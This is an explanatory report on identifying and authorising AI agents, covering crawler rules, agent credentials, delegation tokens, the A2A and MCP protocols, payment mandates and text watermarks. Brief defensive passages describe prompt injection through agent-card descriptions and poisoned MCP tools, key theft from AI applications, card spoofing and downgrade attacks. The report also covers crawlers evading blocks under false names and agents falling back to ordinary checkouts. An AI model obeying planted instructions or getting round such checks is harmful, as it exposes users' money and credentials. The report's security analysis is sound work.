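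Some sites go further and refuse requests from AI crawlers. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that 16.9% of reputable news sites refused two crawler names associated with the AI company Anthropic. But the sites identified crawlers only by the names they sent, so a crawler could get in by using a different name. A crawler that uses a false name can therefore collect both reputable news and misinformation, while one that follows the rules can still collect misinformation but is shut out of many reputable news sites.

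Courts and regulators have given robots.txt only limited force. In December 2025, a federal judge in New York rejected a publisher's claim that OpenAI had bypassed an access control by ignoring the file, which the judge compared to a sign asking people to keep off the grass. But the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to obeying robots.txt.

Do Not Track failed for similar reasons. From 2011, browsers could send websites a one-character request not to track the user. Advertisers, browser makers and privacy groups spent years in a working group without agreeing on what a site had to do when it received one. When Microsoft decided to turn the request on by default, some companies said they would ignore it because it no longer reflected a user's choice. The working group closed in 2019, and Firefox, one of the first browsers to offer the setting,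 later removed it.

Its successor, Global Privacy Control, works in almost the same way. The browser sends the site a request not to sell or share the user's data, but California's privacy law requires the businesses it covers to comply. In 2022, the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle claims by the state's attorney general, including that it had ignored the signal. About a dozen US states now require businesses to honour such signals, and from 1 January 2027 California will require browsers to offer one.

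The comparison is close to a natural experiment, because the technology hardly changed and the main difference was that a regulator could now fine a receiver for ignoring the signal. It is imperfect because Global Privacy Control also asks for something narrower and better defined, which makes it easier to enforce. Regulators still have to bring cases one company at a time, so a small site can ignore the signal with little risk.

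### When a gatekeeper can afford a penalty

| Scheme | Who penalises non-compliance | Level of use | What abusers do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web encryption | Browser makers | About 97% to over 99% of public page loads | Get free certificates |
| Email authentication | Large mailbox providers | DMARC on 48% of leading domains in 2025 | Authenticate their own domains |
| Signed calls | A regulator, one phone company at a time | 54.8% of calls arrive signed | Use lax phone companies |
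| robots.txt | Almost nobody | 60% of reputable news sites bar an AI crawler | Ignore the file or change names |
| Do Not Track | Nobody | Abandoned | Ignored it |
| Global Privacy Control | Regulators in some US states | Binding in about a dozen states | Ignore it and risk a fine |

Web encryption has spread furthest, though no general law requires it. Signed calls have had a legal mandate since 2021 but make up little more than half of traffic. A few powerful receivers seem able to achieve what a mandate alone can't, but they have to be careful, because rejecting parties that lack the signal also annoys the receivers' own customers. Chrome would have looked broken if it had blocked HTTP sites in 2015. Google waited until certificates were free, then labelled HTTP sites, and put a real obstacle in front of them only when few users would meet it. Similarly, Indonesia's internet exchange began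 discarding bad routes only after networks had signed about 90% of all routes.

Gatekeepers explain only part of the difference between web encryption and call signing. Browsers could already check certificates in 2015, so a site that installed one benefited at once. Every company along a phone call's route has to pass the signature on intact, which no single carrier can arrange. Phone companies also have less freedom than browsers to refuse traffic. The FCC requires those that block calls to make all reasonable efforts to let calls from emergency services through, whereas a browser that adds a click before an old recipe site harms nobody.

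In both web encryption and email, the signal became common without making senders honest. Gatekeepers penalised parties that lacked a certificate or a DMARC record, and fraudsters could get these as easily as anyone else. A gatekeeper that wants better behaviour has to penalise bad behaviour separately, as Google and Yahoo do with their limit on spam complaints. If AI agents come to carry credentials as routinely as websites do, perhaps because payment networks require them, dishonest operators will probably have them too.

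### The cost of giving gatekeepers that power

The same power can be useful in an emergency. On 17 October 2026, a researcher reported that somebody had obtained the private keys of eight certificates belonging to eMudhra, an Indian issuer. Anyone with those keys could have issued certificates for websites they didn't control. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, received the report at 20:06 UTC and had blocked the eight certificates by 22:59, according to Jackson's *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*. Chrome blocked them the same day. Neither browser needed an update or a restart. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026) warns that many other programs don't check for revoked certificates and had to wait for software updates.

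Google can also use this power against sites that have done nothing wrong. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), published on 3 December, announces that from 15 March 2027 Chrome will stop trusting issuers' keys of a type called ECDSA P-256, as part of a faster move to cryptography that can withstand quantum computers. Any site whose certificate depends on such a key will have to replace the certificate or have Chrome show visitors a full-page warning. The technical case may well be sound, but one company has given site owners around the world just over three months to comply. They have no vote on the change, and they can't take their visitors elsewhere because Chrome handles roughly two thirds of web browsing.

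This power affects governments too. In 2019, Google, Mozilla and Apple blocked a certificate that Kazakhstan's government had told citizens to install, because the government could use it to read their encrypted traffic. In 2022, sanctions stopped some Russian sites from renewing their certificates with foreign issuers. Russia set up its own issuer, but the major browsers didn't trust it, so visitors to those sites had to accept warnings, install the Russian certificate themselves or switch to a Russian browser.

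Much of the everyday burden falls on small senders. A large retailer can hire somebody to fix its DMARC record, but a club that runs its own mail server may find its newsletter going to spam folders, with little explanation and no practical way to appeal. Some small senders give up and move their mail to Google or Microsoft, which makes the gatekeepers larger. Google also has interests on several sides, since it runs the leading browser and one of the largest mail services, issues certificates and sells advertising. It has used its position mostly for rules that security engineers wanted anyway, but website owners and mail senders have no guarantee that it will continue to do so.

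## How an AI agent can prove who runs it and what it may do

Website certificates all use the same format and certify the same kind of fact, so a browser can require the same proof from every site. AI agents have no equivalent yet, but engineers have proposed several kinds of credential that identify different things and could be used together.

### Software, instance, operator and user

Suppose Fernhill, the company that runs the agent ordering the €900 camera, offers a shopping program called Shopper 3. When the order arrives, forty thousand sessions are open, and one of them belongs to a customer named Ana. Depending on what has gone wrong, the shop might need to identify the software (Shopper 3), the running instance (Ana's session), the operator (Fernhill) or the user (Ana).

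| What the shop identifies | A problem it would help with | What blocking it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Shopper 3 misreads prices | Stop all 40,000 sessions |
| Instance | A malicious page has hijacked Ana's session | Stop one session, though Ana can open another |
| Operator | Fernhill ignores complaints | Stop everything Fernhill runs |
| User | Ana is paying with a stolen card | Stop Ana, whichever agent she uses |

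If the shop knows only the operator, it has to choose between putting up with the hijacked session and turning away 39,999 others.

The four also change at different rates. Ana may keep her account for ten years, while her session lasts twenty minutes and Fernhill replaces the underlying AI model overnight. GLEIF's *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026), a working paper from the foundation behind a global system of company identifiers, notes that agents combine many pieces of software that keep changing. It says that agreeing on a precise, permanent identity for an agent could take a long time, and suggests concentrating in the meantime on who controls the agent and what they allow it to do.

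### An identifier for each instance

Chan and colleagues propose IDs for individual instances of AI systems. Each ID consists of a unique identifier and attached information. The identifier combines a system code with a session code, so the identifier for Ana's agent might be shopper-3:84f2. For a basic version, they suggest attaching the system's documentation, a database of its past incidents, and the IDs of any instances that created this instance or that it created.

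Deciding what counts as a new instance takes some care. Fernhill would issue a new ID whenever Ana started a new chat. If she reopened an old chat, it would keep its ID, because its history might still explain its behaviour. If she asked for a second answer to the same question and continued from both, each branch would have its own ID with a link to the original. If Fernhill trained a version further on new data, that version would also need a new system code.

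The shop would receive the ID with the order, and an auditor or regulator might see it later in the shop's records. Some of the information could be hidden from the shop. For instance, if the ID included Ana's name, Fernhill could reveal it only to the authorities.

Chan and colleagues also imagine a trusted third party that reads a session's history, looks for planted instructions and adds a certificate to the ID if it finds none. The certificate would give the shop evidence about Ana's particular session, which an operator's signature can't do. But the third party would have to read everything Ana had told her agent, and the certificate wouldn't cover a malicious page the agent opened after the check.

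Fernhill has little reason to attach IDs if nobody asks for them. Chan and colleagues therefore expect the pressure to come from the banks and other services that agents use. Governments could make banks ask for an ID when an agent moves a large sum, and services could limit how many requests an agent without one may send. Chan and colleagues recommend limited trials, mainly for agents that handle money or contact people, and would still let agents without IDs use services.

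They concede that users could get around the system. Ana could copy an old conversation into a new session and lose the link to its history. She could write a program that combined answers from Fernhill's agent and a competitor's without either company knowing. She could also lend out her ID, or use it to buy something for somebody else, as an adult can buy beer for a teenager. Linking instances would therefore help more with accidents than with crime.

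IDs could also harm innocent people. If an attacker's agent used Ana's ID to send spam, investigators might accuse her, and she might not know enough about the system to show where it had failed. Chan and colleagues therefore say an ID should probably not be the only evidence in an investigation.

### Signing a web request

Web Bot Auth is less ambitious and closer to widespread use. It identifies only the operator. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), by engineers at Cloudflare and Google, describes how automated programs can sign their requests so that websites can verify who sent them. The design uses HTTP Message Signatures, an existing standard for signing chosen parts of a web request. An order from Fernhill's agent would go like this:

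1. Fernhill creates a pair of keys and publishes the public one in a directory at a standard address on its website, fernhill.example.
2. When the agent is ready to order, its software adds a line to the request, called Signature-Agent, that tells the shop where to find the directory.
3. The software uses Fernhill's private key to sign parts of the request, including the shop's web address, the current time and an expiry time one minute later.
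4. The shop fetches the directory, or uses a copy it saved earlier, and checks the signature and the times.

The shop now knows that somebody with Fernhill's private key signed a request to it within the last minute, but not who Ana is, whether she wanted a camera or which software chose it. Fernhill may well use one key for thousands of sessions, in which case the shop can't tell a hijacked session from the rest by its signature.

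The shop may not learn much from the name fernhill.example either. Anyone can register a domain and publish a key there, just as fraudsters can get certificates for phishing sites. The shop still needs a list of operators it trusts, or a record of how this one has behaved. Signatures let it build that record, because other operators can't use Fernhill's name without its key. The Signature Agent Card draft, a companion proposal, would let operators publish more about themselves, such as their purpose and how often they expect to send requests. These would be the operator's own claims, although a shop could check the stated request rate against its logs.

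A valid signature may also cover less than the shop assumes. If Fernhill's software signs the shop's address and the times but not the order itself, a thief who copies the signature within that minute could attach it to a different order. The software can prevent this by signing the order's text as well. A code that the shop accepts only once would stop the thief from sending the same order twice.

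The Web Bot Auth standard is late. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, set up a working group to develop it. According to *web-bot-auth*, a blogger's guide to the protocol, the group was due to submit its main specifications for approval by 30 April 2026. But Meunier and Major were still revising their individual proposal in August, and the working group's version, *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (IETF, 2026), was still a draft in September. Some operators already sign their requests, so websites can use the method now, but websites that do may have to change their software later.

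### Passing a permission along

A signature from Fernhill can't show what Ana allowed. Most designs show this by building on OAuth 2.0, the standard behind the screens that ask whether one app may use your account with another. It lets a calendar service read your flight bookings without knowing your airline password. OpenID Connect adds a way for an identity provider, such as your email company, to confirm who you are.

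South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, extend these standards to agents. Their design uses three tokens, which are small files that a service can check:

- A user ID token contains information about Ana, signed by her identity provider.
- An agent ID token describes the agent and may include its known limitations.
- A delegation token, signed by Ana, refers to the other two and sets out what the agent may do and until when.

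On Monday, Ana logs in with her identity provider, which issues the first token. Fernhill's software registers her agent with the same provider, perhaps automatically when she creates it. Ana then signs a delegation token that lets the agent spend up to €1,000 on photographic equipment until Friday at 18:00. On Tuesday, the agent presents the tokens to the camera shop with its €900 order. The shop checks them with the identity provider, sees that the order is within the limits and accepts it.

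Ana also needs a memory card. Her agent creates a sub-agent to find one and gives it a narrower permission, to spend up to €60 before noon on Wednesday. The sub-agent finds a card for €45 at a second shop. That shop has to check that Ana's original permission is still valid, that the agent passed on no more authority than it had, and that the order fits the sub-agent's own limits. If all three checks succeed, the sub-agent buys the card and €55 of Ana's budget remains.

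Narrowing the permission at each step doesn't guarantee that total spending stays within the limit. Suppose that, before buying anything, the agent had created three sub-agents and allowed each to spend €400. Each limit is below €1,000, so three shops could each check the whole chain, find nothing wrong and together sell Ana €1,200 worth of equipment. The agent could instead give each sub-agent a third of the budget, but then none could buy the €900 camera. A better solution is for one party that sees every purchase, such as Ana's card issuer, to keep a running total and refuse any payment that would take it over €1,000. South and colleagues similarly recommend that a booking service store the card details and enforce the spending limit, so that the agent never has the card number.

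Designers disagree on how sub-agents should get permission. GLEIF leaves open whether an agent should pass on its authority or each sub-agent should need its own separately issued credential. Separate credentials would give Ana more control, but she would soon tire of approving sub-agents that exist for thirty seconds. NIST's August post mentions work on "transaction tokens", which are meant to carry the original permission along a chain of people and agents and narrow it at each step.

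### Cancelling a permission

Suppose instead that Ana changes her mind and revokes the delegation token at 10:00 on Wednesday, before the sub-agent has bought the memory card. The sub-agent's permission depends on hers, so any shop that checks the whole chain will refuse the order. But a shop that checked at 9:45 and reuses the result for half an hour would still accept the order until 10:15.

Delays in detecting a cancelled permission matter more when agents handle larger sums. If a company's agent transfers €10,000 every minute and its bank checks for cancellations only every half hour, up to 30 transfers, worth €300,000, could go through after the company cancels. Checking every link in the chain before every payment would prevent most of this, but it requires more checks as chains get longer and payments more frequent. GLEIF says further work is needed on how long a delay is acceptable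 and who bears the loss during it. For short tasks, issuing a permission that expires within a few minutes is often easier, because nobody has to cancel it.

### Turning instructions into limits

Ana probably asked her agent for a good camera that wasn't too expensive, rather than telling it to "spend up to €1,000 on photographic equipment until Friday at 18:00". South and colleagues suggest that an AI model translate requests like hers into precise rules, which the user then checks and approves.

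They recommend basing the rules on resources, such as accounts, websites and files, because ordinary software can enforce those rules. Rules about tasks are much harder to enforce, since no program can reliably tell whether an agent is "finding a good camera". If a malicious page persuades Ana's agent to buy gift cards, a limit on the kind of shop can still stop the purchase, but it can't stop the agent from choosing a terrible camera.

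The agent could also ask Ana whenever it is unsure, but it seems better to let fixed rules handle routine purchases and to ask her only about unusual ones. NIST and South et al. both warn that people who see too many requests start approving them without reading. NIST compares this to an attack in which criminals who have stolen a password send the owner repeated login prompts until the owner approves one.

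Many people skip all this and give the agent their password. NIST says this has quickly become common and will continue unless the secure method is also the easy one.

### The company behind the agent

The shop may know that fernhill.example signed the request without knowing which company owns that domain. Banks already identify companies by the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a 20-character code that refers to one legal entity, such as a company or a fund. According to *AGTP-LEI* (2026), a draft that proposes using LEIs for agents, several financial regulators, including the US Securities and Exchange Commission, rely on the LEI in official reporting.

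An LEI code alone doesn't prove who is using it, because anyone can copy it. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) therefore oversees a digitally signed version, the verifiable LEI (vLEI). It accredits issuers, which give companies credentials that other parties can check. Further credentials can show that a person holds a particular position in the company.

GLEIF's paper proposes adding an "agent mandate credential" below these. In its example, a company's chief financial officer authorises an agent to move money between currencies, up to a set amount per transfer and for a limited period. The agent sends each payment instruction to a payment provider, with the credentials for the company, the officer and the agent. The provider checks that each credential is genuine, that the officer hasn't cancelled the mandate and that the transfer is within the mandate's limits. It then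 makes the payment without giving the agent the account's login details.

For payments between companies, this is a stronger design than a signature linked to a web domain, because it leads to a registered company and a named officer. It would help the camera shop less, because Ana is a private shopper and couldn't have a vLEI, although Fernhill could.

The mandate also can't show that the agent making the payment still has the configuration the officer approved. GLEIF acknowledges this gap, and also that it is unsettled who should decide whether each payment goes ahead. The candidates, each with a commercial reason to want the role, include the company itself, its bank, the payment network, a specialist start-up and an identity network such as GLEIF's own.

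GLEIF oversees the system it promotes, which is a reason to discount its enthusiasm somewhat, but it is fairly open about how much remains to be built. GLEIF's *When AI agents transact, who stands behind them?* (Kech, 2026) argues that the law already assigns responsibility for what agents do, but that there is still no fast way to prove which organisation stands behind one. It describes Agent-Anchor, which attaches an organisation's credentials to an automated agent, as a prototype. The mandate credential still needs an agreed format, and payment providers need a standard way to check it, without which GLEIF says the model can't scale.

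### What NIST is working on

The most prominent official effort is at NIST, which published its concept paper on agent identity in February 2026. Booth and colleagues exclude external agents from untrusted sources and limit the possible use cases to three kinds of agent that work inside an organisation: software development agents, office assistants and security tools. They plan to build working examples from commercial products in NIST's laboratories and publish a guide for others to follow.

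The paper mostly considers existing standards, including OAuth, OpenID Connect and SPIFFE. SPIFFE gives each running program its own cryptographic identity. It suits a company that controls the computers its agents run on, but the camera shop doesn't control Fernhill's computers.

The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), which announces a NIST talk scheduled for 10 November. The announcement still described the laboratory project as a plan. Meanwhile, NIST finalised related guidelines in September on protecting access tokens from theft and misuse, and on 27 October it followed its August post with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth and colleagues, 2026).

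Companies and standards bodies clearly want guidance, though not necessarily rules. The OpenID Foundation's *OIDF responds to NIST on AI agent security* (2026), which answered a separate NIST request, says most deployments rely on makeshift arrangements such as manually maintained access lists. The foundation asked NIST to point organisations towards emerging standards and avoid prescriptive mandates, because teams cut corners when security rules are too burdensome.

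For consumers, the work is at an earlier stage. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops ways to log in without passwords, is looking at giving agents their own logins, linked to the user's identity. If this worked, Ana would no longer have to share her password, and the shop could tell her agent's visits from her own.

### Registering every agent

Some officials want agents to have an identity from the moment they are created. Breaking Defense's *Agentic AI turning Zero Trust cybersecurity 'on its head'* (2026) reports on an August speech by Doug Cossa, the intelligence official who called for digital IDs. It describes the emerging requirement as a digital "birth certificate" for people, devices and agents. Cossa was concerned about government networks, where security staff try to give each user as little access as possible, but an agent may need broad access to work on its own.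 He argued that the government has to start with a common identity system, and planned to begin testing identity tools that autumn.

A government can require agents on its own networks to be registered because it decides what connects to them. Registering every agent in the world would be much harder, but there is a reasonable case for trying. If registration is voluntary, the most dangerous operators can stay out, and a missing registration number means little. A shared register would also let a shop in Lisbon learn that an agent had cheated one in Oslo. The burden on honest users could be small, since a company like Fernhill could register each agent automatically.

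The main objection concerns open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained model for anyone to download. Somebody who runs one on their own computer has no company like Fernhill to issue or withhold an identifier, or to shut the agent down. A registry could refuse to give this person a number, but the agent would still run without one. If a law made developers include code that attached an identifier, the user could delete the code. NIST notes that even within a single organisation, it is hard to keep a central register when agents run on employees' own computers.

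The objection also applies to many agents built on closed models. A user can run a program on their own computer that sends questions to a company's model and acts on the answers. The company sees the questions, but the user's program visits the websites and places the orders. Even if the company attached an identifier to each answer, the program could leave it out of everything it sent.

Chan and colleagues respond that people who run their own agents should have an easy way to get IDs, and suggest an automatic issuer like Let's Encrypt. Otherwise, services that required IDs would lock these people out or push them towards a large company's agent. But an automatically issued ID would show only that the same key was behind several requests, unless the issuer also checked who the user was. Honest users might accept such a check, but a criminal could avoid it by running an agent without an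 ID.

A registry can't control which agents exist, but services can demand identification for particular actions. A bank that knows who holds an account can hold that person responsible for a transfer, whether or not the software that requested it is registered. A phone company can likewise identify a customer before letting their agent make thousands of calls. An agent that only searches public websites for security flaws may have no account to check, so registering it would depend on the cooperation of whoever sent it.

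## Agent protocols: what agents declare to each other and which standards compete

A credential can show the camera shop who runs Ana's agent, but the agent still has to find out where to send the order, what the shop can do for it and how to learn the result. Developers can write custom code for each pairing, but 50 kinds of agent and 200 shops could require 10,000 connections. An interoperability protocol is a shared set of conventions for these exchanges, so each agent and each shop needs only one implementation, or 250 in all. The two best-known protocols are Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google announced in April 2025 so that agents could hand work to each other, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect AI applications to tools and data.

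### Reserving a camera through A2A

Suppose the shop runs its own sales agent, and Ana's agent asks it to reserve a €900 camera. The table follows the steps in Rijo's *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (2026).

| Step | What Ana's agent can check | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| It fetches the shop's agent card, a file at a fixed web address | The website's certificate, and the card's signature if there is one | That the domain belongs to an honest shop |
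| It reads the card, which lists the sales agent's skills, its addresses and how callers must log in | That the card has the right format | Every skill and description |
| It logs in and sends its request | That the connection is encrypted | What the shop will do with the request |
| The sales agent opens a task and reports that it is working, or needs more information | That the reports concern the right task | That the reports are true |
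| The sales agent marks the task completed and returns a reservation | That a reservation arrived | That a camera is on the shelf |

The sales agent's reasoning and tools stay hidden throughout, so Ana's agent sees only what the shop chooses to return.

Some of the checks are optional. Version 1.0 of A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires encrypted connections in production, but only recommends that the client check the server's certificate. It lets a shop sign its agent card and recommends that clients verify any signature they find. The server must authenticate every request according to the requirements it has declared, but specification.website's *A2A agent cards* lists those requirements among the card's optional fields, so a shop can declare none and accept requests from anyone.

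A missing signature matters because the card determines where the work goes. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, a two-part guide for developers, describes an attack in which somebody copies a trusted card and changes only the address. In another attack, somebody hides instructions in the card's descriptions, which the other agent's AI model reads. A signature can expose a card that was altered in transit. It can't help if the signer wrote the malicious description, and the client still has to decide whether to deal with the signer.

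The shop also can't count on a card to describe the agent calling it, because A2A requires only the agent receiving the call to publish one. The shop learns about its caller from the login, which might identify Fernhill but not Ana. Engineers at Eon, a cloud data company, ran into this problem when they used A2A inside their own assistant. They would still choose A2A again, but they report in the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* that the protocol didn't carry the identity of the person asking, or enough about the sources of an answer for a second person to check it.

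### Checking stock through MCP

With MCP, the shop doesn't need an agent. It offers tools, which are ordinary functions that an AI application can call:

1. The application running Ana's agent asks the shop's MCP server for its tools, and receives a name, a description and the expected inputs for each. If it connects over the web, a certificate can confirm the server's domain. The descriptions are the shop's own claims.
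2. The AI model reads the descriptions and picks a tool called check_stock. The application can check that the inputs have the right form.
3. The application sends the camera's model number. If the server requires a login, it checks that the caller has permission.
4. The server runs the function and returns "3 in stock". The application has only the server's word for this.

A June 2026 draft of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification makes authorization optional. Web-based servers that support authorization should follow the standard procedure, while a server on the user's own computer takes its credentials from its environment. The final revision came out on 28 July. Its biggest change was to how MCP communicates, according to *What the July 2026 MCP Revision Means for Identity* by Descope, a company that sells login software.

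Trusting tool descriptions has already caused security failures in tests. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026) describes a server offering a "random fact of the day" that behaved well at first and later tried to steal data or manipulate other tools. The security company Invariant Labs used attacks of this kind to extract login keys from the popular AI applications Claude Desktop and Cursor. An application could keep a copy of the descriptions its user approved and refuse to continue if they changed, but this would miss a server that changed its behaviour without changing its description.

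### Who pays for a bad order

Neither protocol settles the payment. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), published in September 2025, adds mandates, which are signed records of what the user agreed to. When Ana buys the camera, the shop's software lists the item and the €900 price in a cart and signs it, which commits the shop to that price. Ana reads and approves the cart on her phone, which adds her signature. Another mandate shows the card network and her bank that an agent took part. If Ana expects to be asleep when the camera comes into stock, she can instead sign an instruction beforehand, with a price limit and an expiry time.

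Three other schemes launched in the same year, and they differ in who vouches for the order.

| Scheme, as launched in 2025 | What the shop receives | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| Google's AP2 | A signed cart and the user's approval | The shop signs the cart and Ana signs the approval |
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | A signed web request | Fernhill signs it, and Visa has approved Fernhill's agent |
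| Mastercard's Agent Pay | A substitute card number tied to a registered agent | Mastercard, once Ana has consented |
| OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol | A payment token limited to one shop and a maximum amount | The payment company, once Ana has confirmed the order in ChatGPT |

When no valid mandate exists, card rules and consumer law decide who bears the loss. If Ana denies ordering the camera, EU law generally makes her bank refund her unless it can show that she authorised the payment or was seriously careless. The bank can usually recover the money from the shop, but it usually bears the loss itself if the payment passed its own security check. A mandate gives the shop evidence for the dispute. The mandate helps Ana less if her agent stays within its limits but buys the wrong camera, because she did authorise a purchase. She would have to return the camera or complain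 to Fernhill.

Payment networks can enforce rules by deciding who bears losses, while A2A and MCP have no such mechanism. In October 2015, the main US card networks moved the cost of counterfeit-card fraud onto shops that couldn't read chip cards. Shops bought chip readers even though no law required them to, and within a few years counterfeit fraud had fallen by about three quarters at those that switched, though much of the fraud moved online.

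The same threat would be weaker for mandates because online shops already bear much of the loss from fraud. Suppose a shop makes €90 on a genuine €900 order and loses €830 on a fraudulent one, which is the camera's cost plus a €20 fee. It still profits from orders without mandates as long as fewer than 9.8% are fraudulent. In the earlier example where 30% of honest callers carried tags, an untagged caller had a 2.8% chance of being malicious, so this shop would keep serving untagged callers. A promise from the network to move the loss to the bank whenever a shop had obtained a valid mandate would probably work better, because it would give shops a reason to ask for one.

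It is harder to deal with Ana's agent typing her card number into the shop's ordinary checkout page. This looks like any other online payment to the network, which can't penalise the missing mandate without also penalising people who do their own shopping. Payment networks can therefore enforce mandates on agents that identify themselves as agents, but have much less control over the rest. They have no control over an agent that sends scam messages or attacks a server without buying anything.

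### Which standards have joined and which still compete

Agent messaging has consolidated quickly. In June 2025, Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. IBM's Agent Communication Protocol merged into A2A in August 2025 (Ghumare). On 17 August 2026, A2A moved into the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation, which already hosted MCP. That foundation had 305 members by late October (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026), including payment companies that back different schemes, such as Visa and Stripe.

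A2A and MCP share a foundation but are separate protocols. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) describes them as complementary, with MCP connecting applications to tools and A2A connecting independent agents. Companies still choose between them. Lane (2026), in *Splunk Put An A2A Card On Its Agent Observability Docs*, reports that Splunk's competitors Datadog and New Relic went straight to MCP.

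A2A has far more backers than users. More than 150 organisations support it, and the foundation reports production use in finance and supply chains. But *Talking to Agents with a2a (as a human!)* (Dougherty, 2026) finds that few people use it, though many development tools support it, and that most multi-agent systems still run on a single machine. *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*, an online directory, lists 421 providers with agent cards, of which 258 follow the specification. Many cards offer very little. *OpenSea Ships An A2A Card That Points At Real Work* (Lane, 2026) finds that most of the companies reviewed offer one generic skill, served by their documentation host.

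A2A defines no standard registry, so how to find agents remains unsettled. The *ARD Specification* proposes a common way to search for agents, tools and MCP servers and to verify who published each entry.

A shop that supports only MCP can still serve an A2A agent through a bridge, a program that translates between the two. But once the bridge rewrites a message, the sender's digital signature no longer matches it. Shortening a card can also remove its signature. The trimmed format in Google Cloud's *AgentCard* has five fields, and none holds a signature. The shop also sees the bridge's login instead of Fernhill's, unless the bridge passes on separate proof. The OpenID Foundation warns that after several such steps, the last service may be unable to identify the person who started the chain.

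A bridge can also lose A2A's ability to pause a task until Ana approves it, because an MCP tool call by default waits only for the server to respond. Agentic AI Foundation's *Handle Long-Running MCP Tool Calls with the Tasks Extension* describes an addition that lets a server request more input, but both sides have to support it. The bridge could forward the original signed request along with its translation, but the shop would then need software that understands A2A signatures, which is part of what the bridge was meant to make unnecessary.

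### Waiting for a winner or choosing one early

If three protocols survive, the 50 agents and 200 shops might need 750 implementations instead of 250. That is wasteful, but still far fewer than the 10,000 needed to connect every agent to every shop separately. Waiting for a single protocol also prolongs the period in which agents use passwords and ordinary web pages because they have nothing better.

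An early mandate could have locked in a format that its designers soon abandoned. If a government had required A2A in June 2025, the prescribed address for agent cards would have been out of date by the end of July. A2A's version 1.0, which the project froze in March 2026, changed the message format so much that software written for version 0.3 could not read the new messages. MCP's July 2026 revision also broke with the previous version by removing the exchange that opened each session.

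Agent protocols are easier to change than car radios. A car's owner might be stuck with the wrong radio for fifteen years, whereas Fernhill can add a second protocol to every copy of its agent in one update. If 60% of shops support A2A and 60% support MCP, independently of each other, an agent that supports both can reach 84% of shops. Choosing the wrong standard therefore does much less harm in software, and governments have less need to pick the winner.

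Somebody still has to write and install the updates. The JavaScript toolkit for A2A 1.0 became ready for general use four months after the specification froze, and an early test version of the Java toolkit from Quarkus, a software project, deliberately dropped support for version 0.3. An agent that its developer no longer maintains is about as hard to update as an old car. Supporting several versions also gives attackers more code to probe.

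A regulator could avoid most of this by specifying what the parties must be able to prove, such as who operates the agent and what the user allowed, and leaving the message format open. EU payment law already works roughly this way. It requires banks to check most online payments with two independent kinds of evidence, such as a password and a fingerprint, but doesn't prescribe a particular product.

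### When the two sides share no protocol

An A2A client that finds no connection method it supports is meant to stop. If the only problem is the version, the server returns an error and can list the versions it accepts. But Fernhill has a commercial reason to make its agent try another way to buy the camera Ana wants. The agent can open the shop's web pages and click through the checkout as a person would.

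Many sites try to block automated visitors. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) cites CAPTCHAs and Cloudflare's July 2025 decision to block AI crawlers unless a site permits them. The paper proposes that agents state their identity, the person they represent and their purpose with each web request, and that sites publish rules for agents and limit their request rate instead of blocking them. This would give honest agents a better fallback, but without signatures a dishonest agent could declare anything.

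When an agent uses the ordinary checkout, the protocols' protections don't apply. The shop gets no mandate and may not learn that an agent placed the order. If the agent logs in with Ana's password, the shop's records will show only Ana.

Attackers can also strip the signature from a signed card, a downgrade attack like the one that weakens path signing in internet routing. Suppose Ana's agent finds the shop through an online catalogue, and an attacker breaks into the catalogue, changes the address on the shop's card and deletes the signature. Because signing is optional, the altered card looks like one that was never signed, and an agent that accepts unsigned cards will send the order to the attacker.

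Web browsers have a partial remedy. A site can require a browser to refuse unencrypted connections on future visits and use only HTTPS. An agent could similarly record that the camera shop signs its cards and reject any unsigned one. This wouldn't protect Ana's first order, because the agent would have no record of the shop yet.

The OpenID Foundation recommends that systems refuse to continue when verification fails, and warns against falling back silently. Refusing is right when a card's signature is wrong, but if agents also refused every card without a signature, they might have few shops left to use. It seems more practical to set the rule according to the stakes. Ana's agent could read prices from an unsigned source, but before paying there it would have to tell her that the usual protections were missing and get her approval.

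## Watermarks and provenance labels on AI output

Credentials and agent cards describe the agent that makes a request, but what an agent writes or draws can circulate long after its session ends. The camera shop publishes customer reviews and may want to know which ones an AI wrote. Companies mark AI output in two main ways. A watermark is a statistical or hidden pattern in the output itself that a detector can recognise. Provenance metadata is a signed record, attached to a file, of how the file was made and edited.

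### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities and picks one at random. Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, showed how to hide a pattern in these random choices. Suppose somebody asks an AI for a camera review of 200 tokens, or about 150 words:

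1. The software feeds a secret key and the previous token into a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The green share is called γ (gamma), here one half.
2. It adds a small bonus to the score of every green token.
3. The model picks a token as usual, but is now more likely to pick a green one.
4. The software makes a new split for the next token, and so on to the end of the review.

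Anyone with the key can recreate the splits and count the green tokens. A human reviewer doesn't know which tokens are green, so about half of them will be green by luck. For a text with T tokens, of which g are green, the detector calculates:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The numerator is the number of green tokens beyond what chance would produce, and the denominator is the typical size of a chance fluctuation. If 130 of the review's 200 tokens are green, the excess is 30, the typical fluctuation is 7.07 and z is 4.2. By the formula, about one in 90,000 human texts would score that high.

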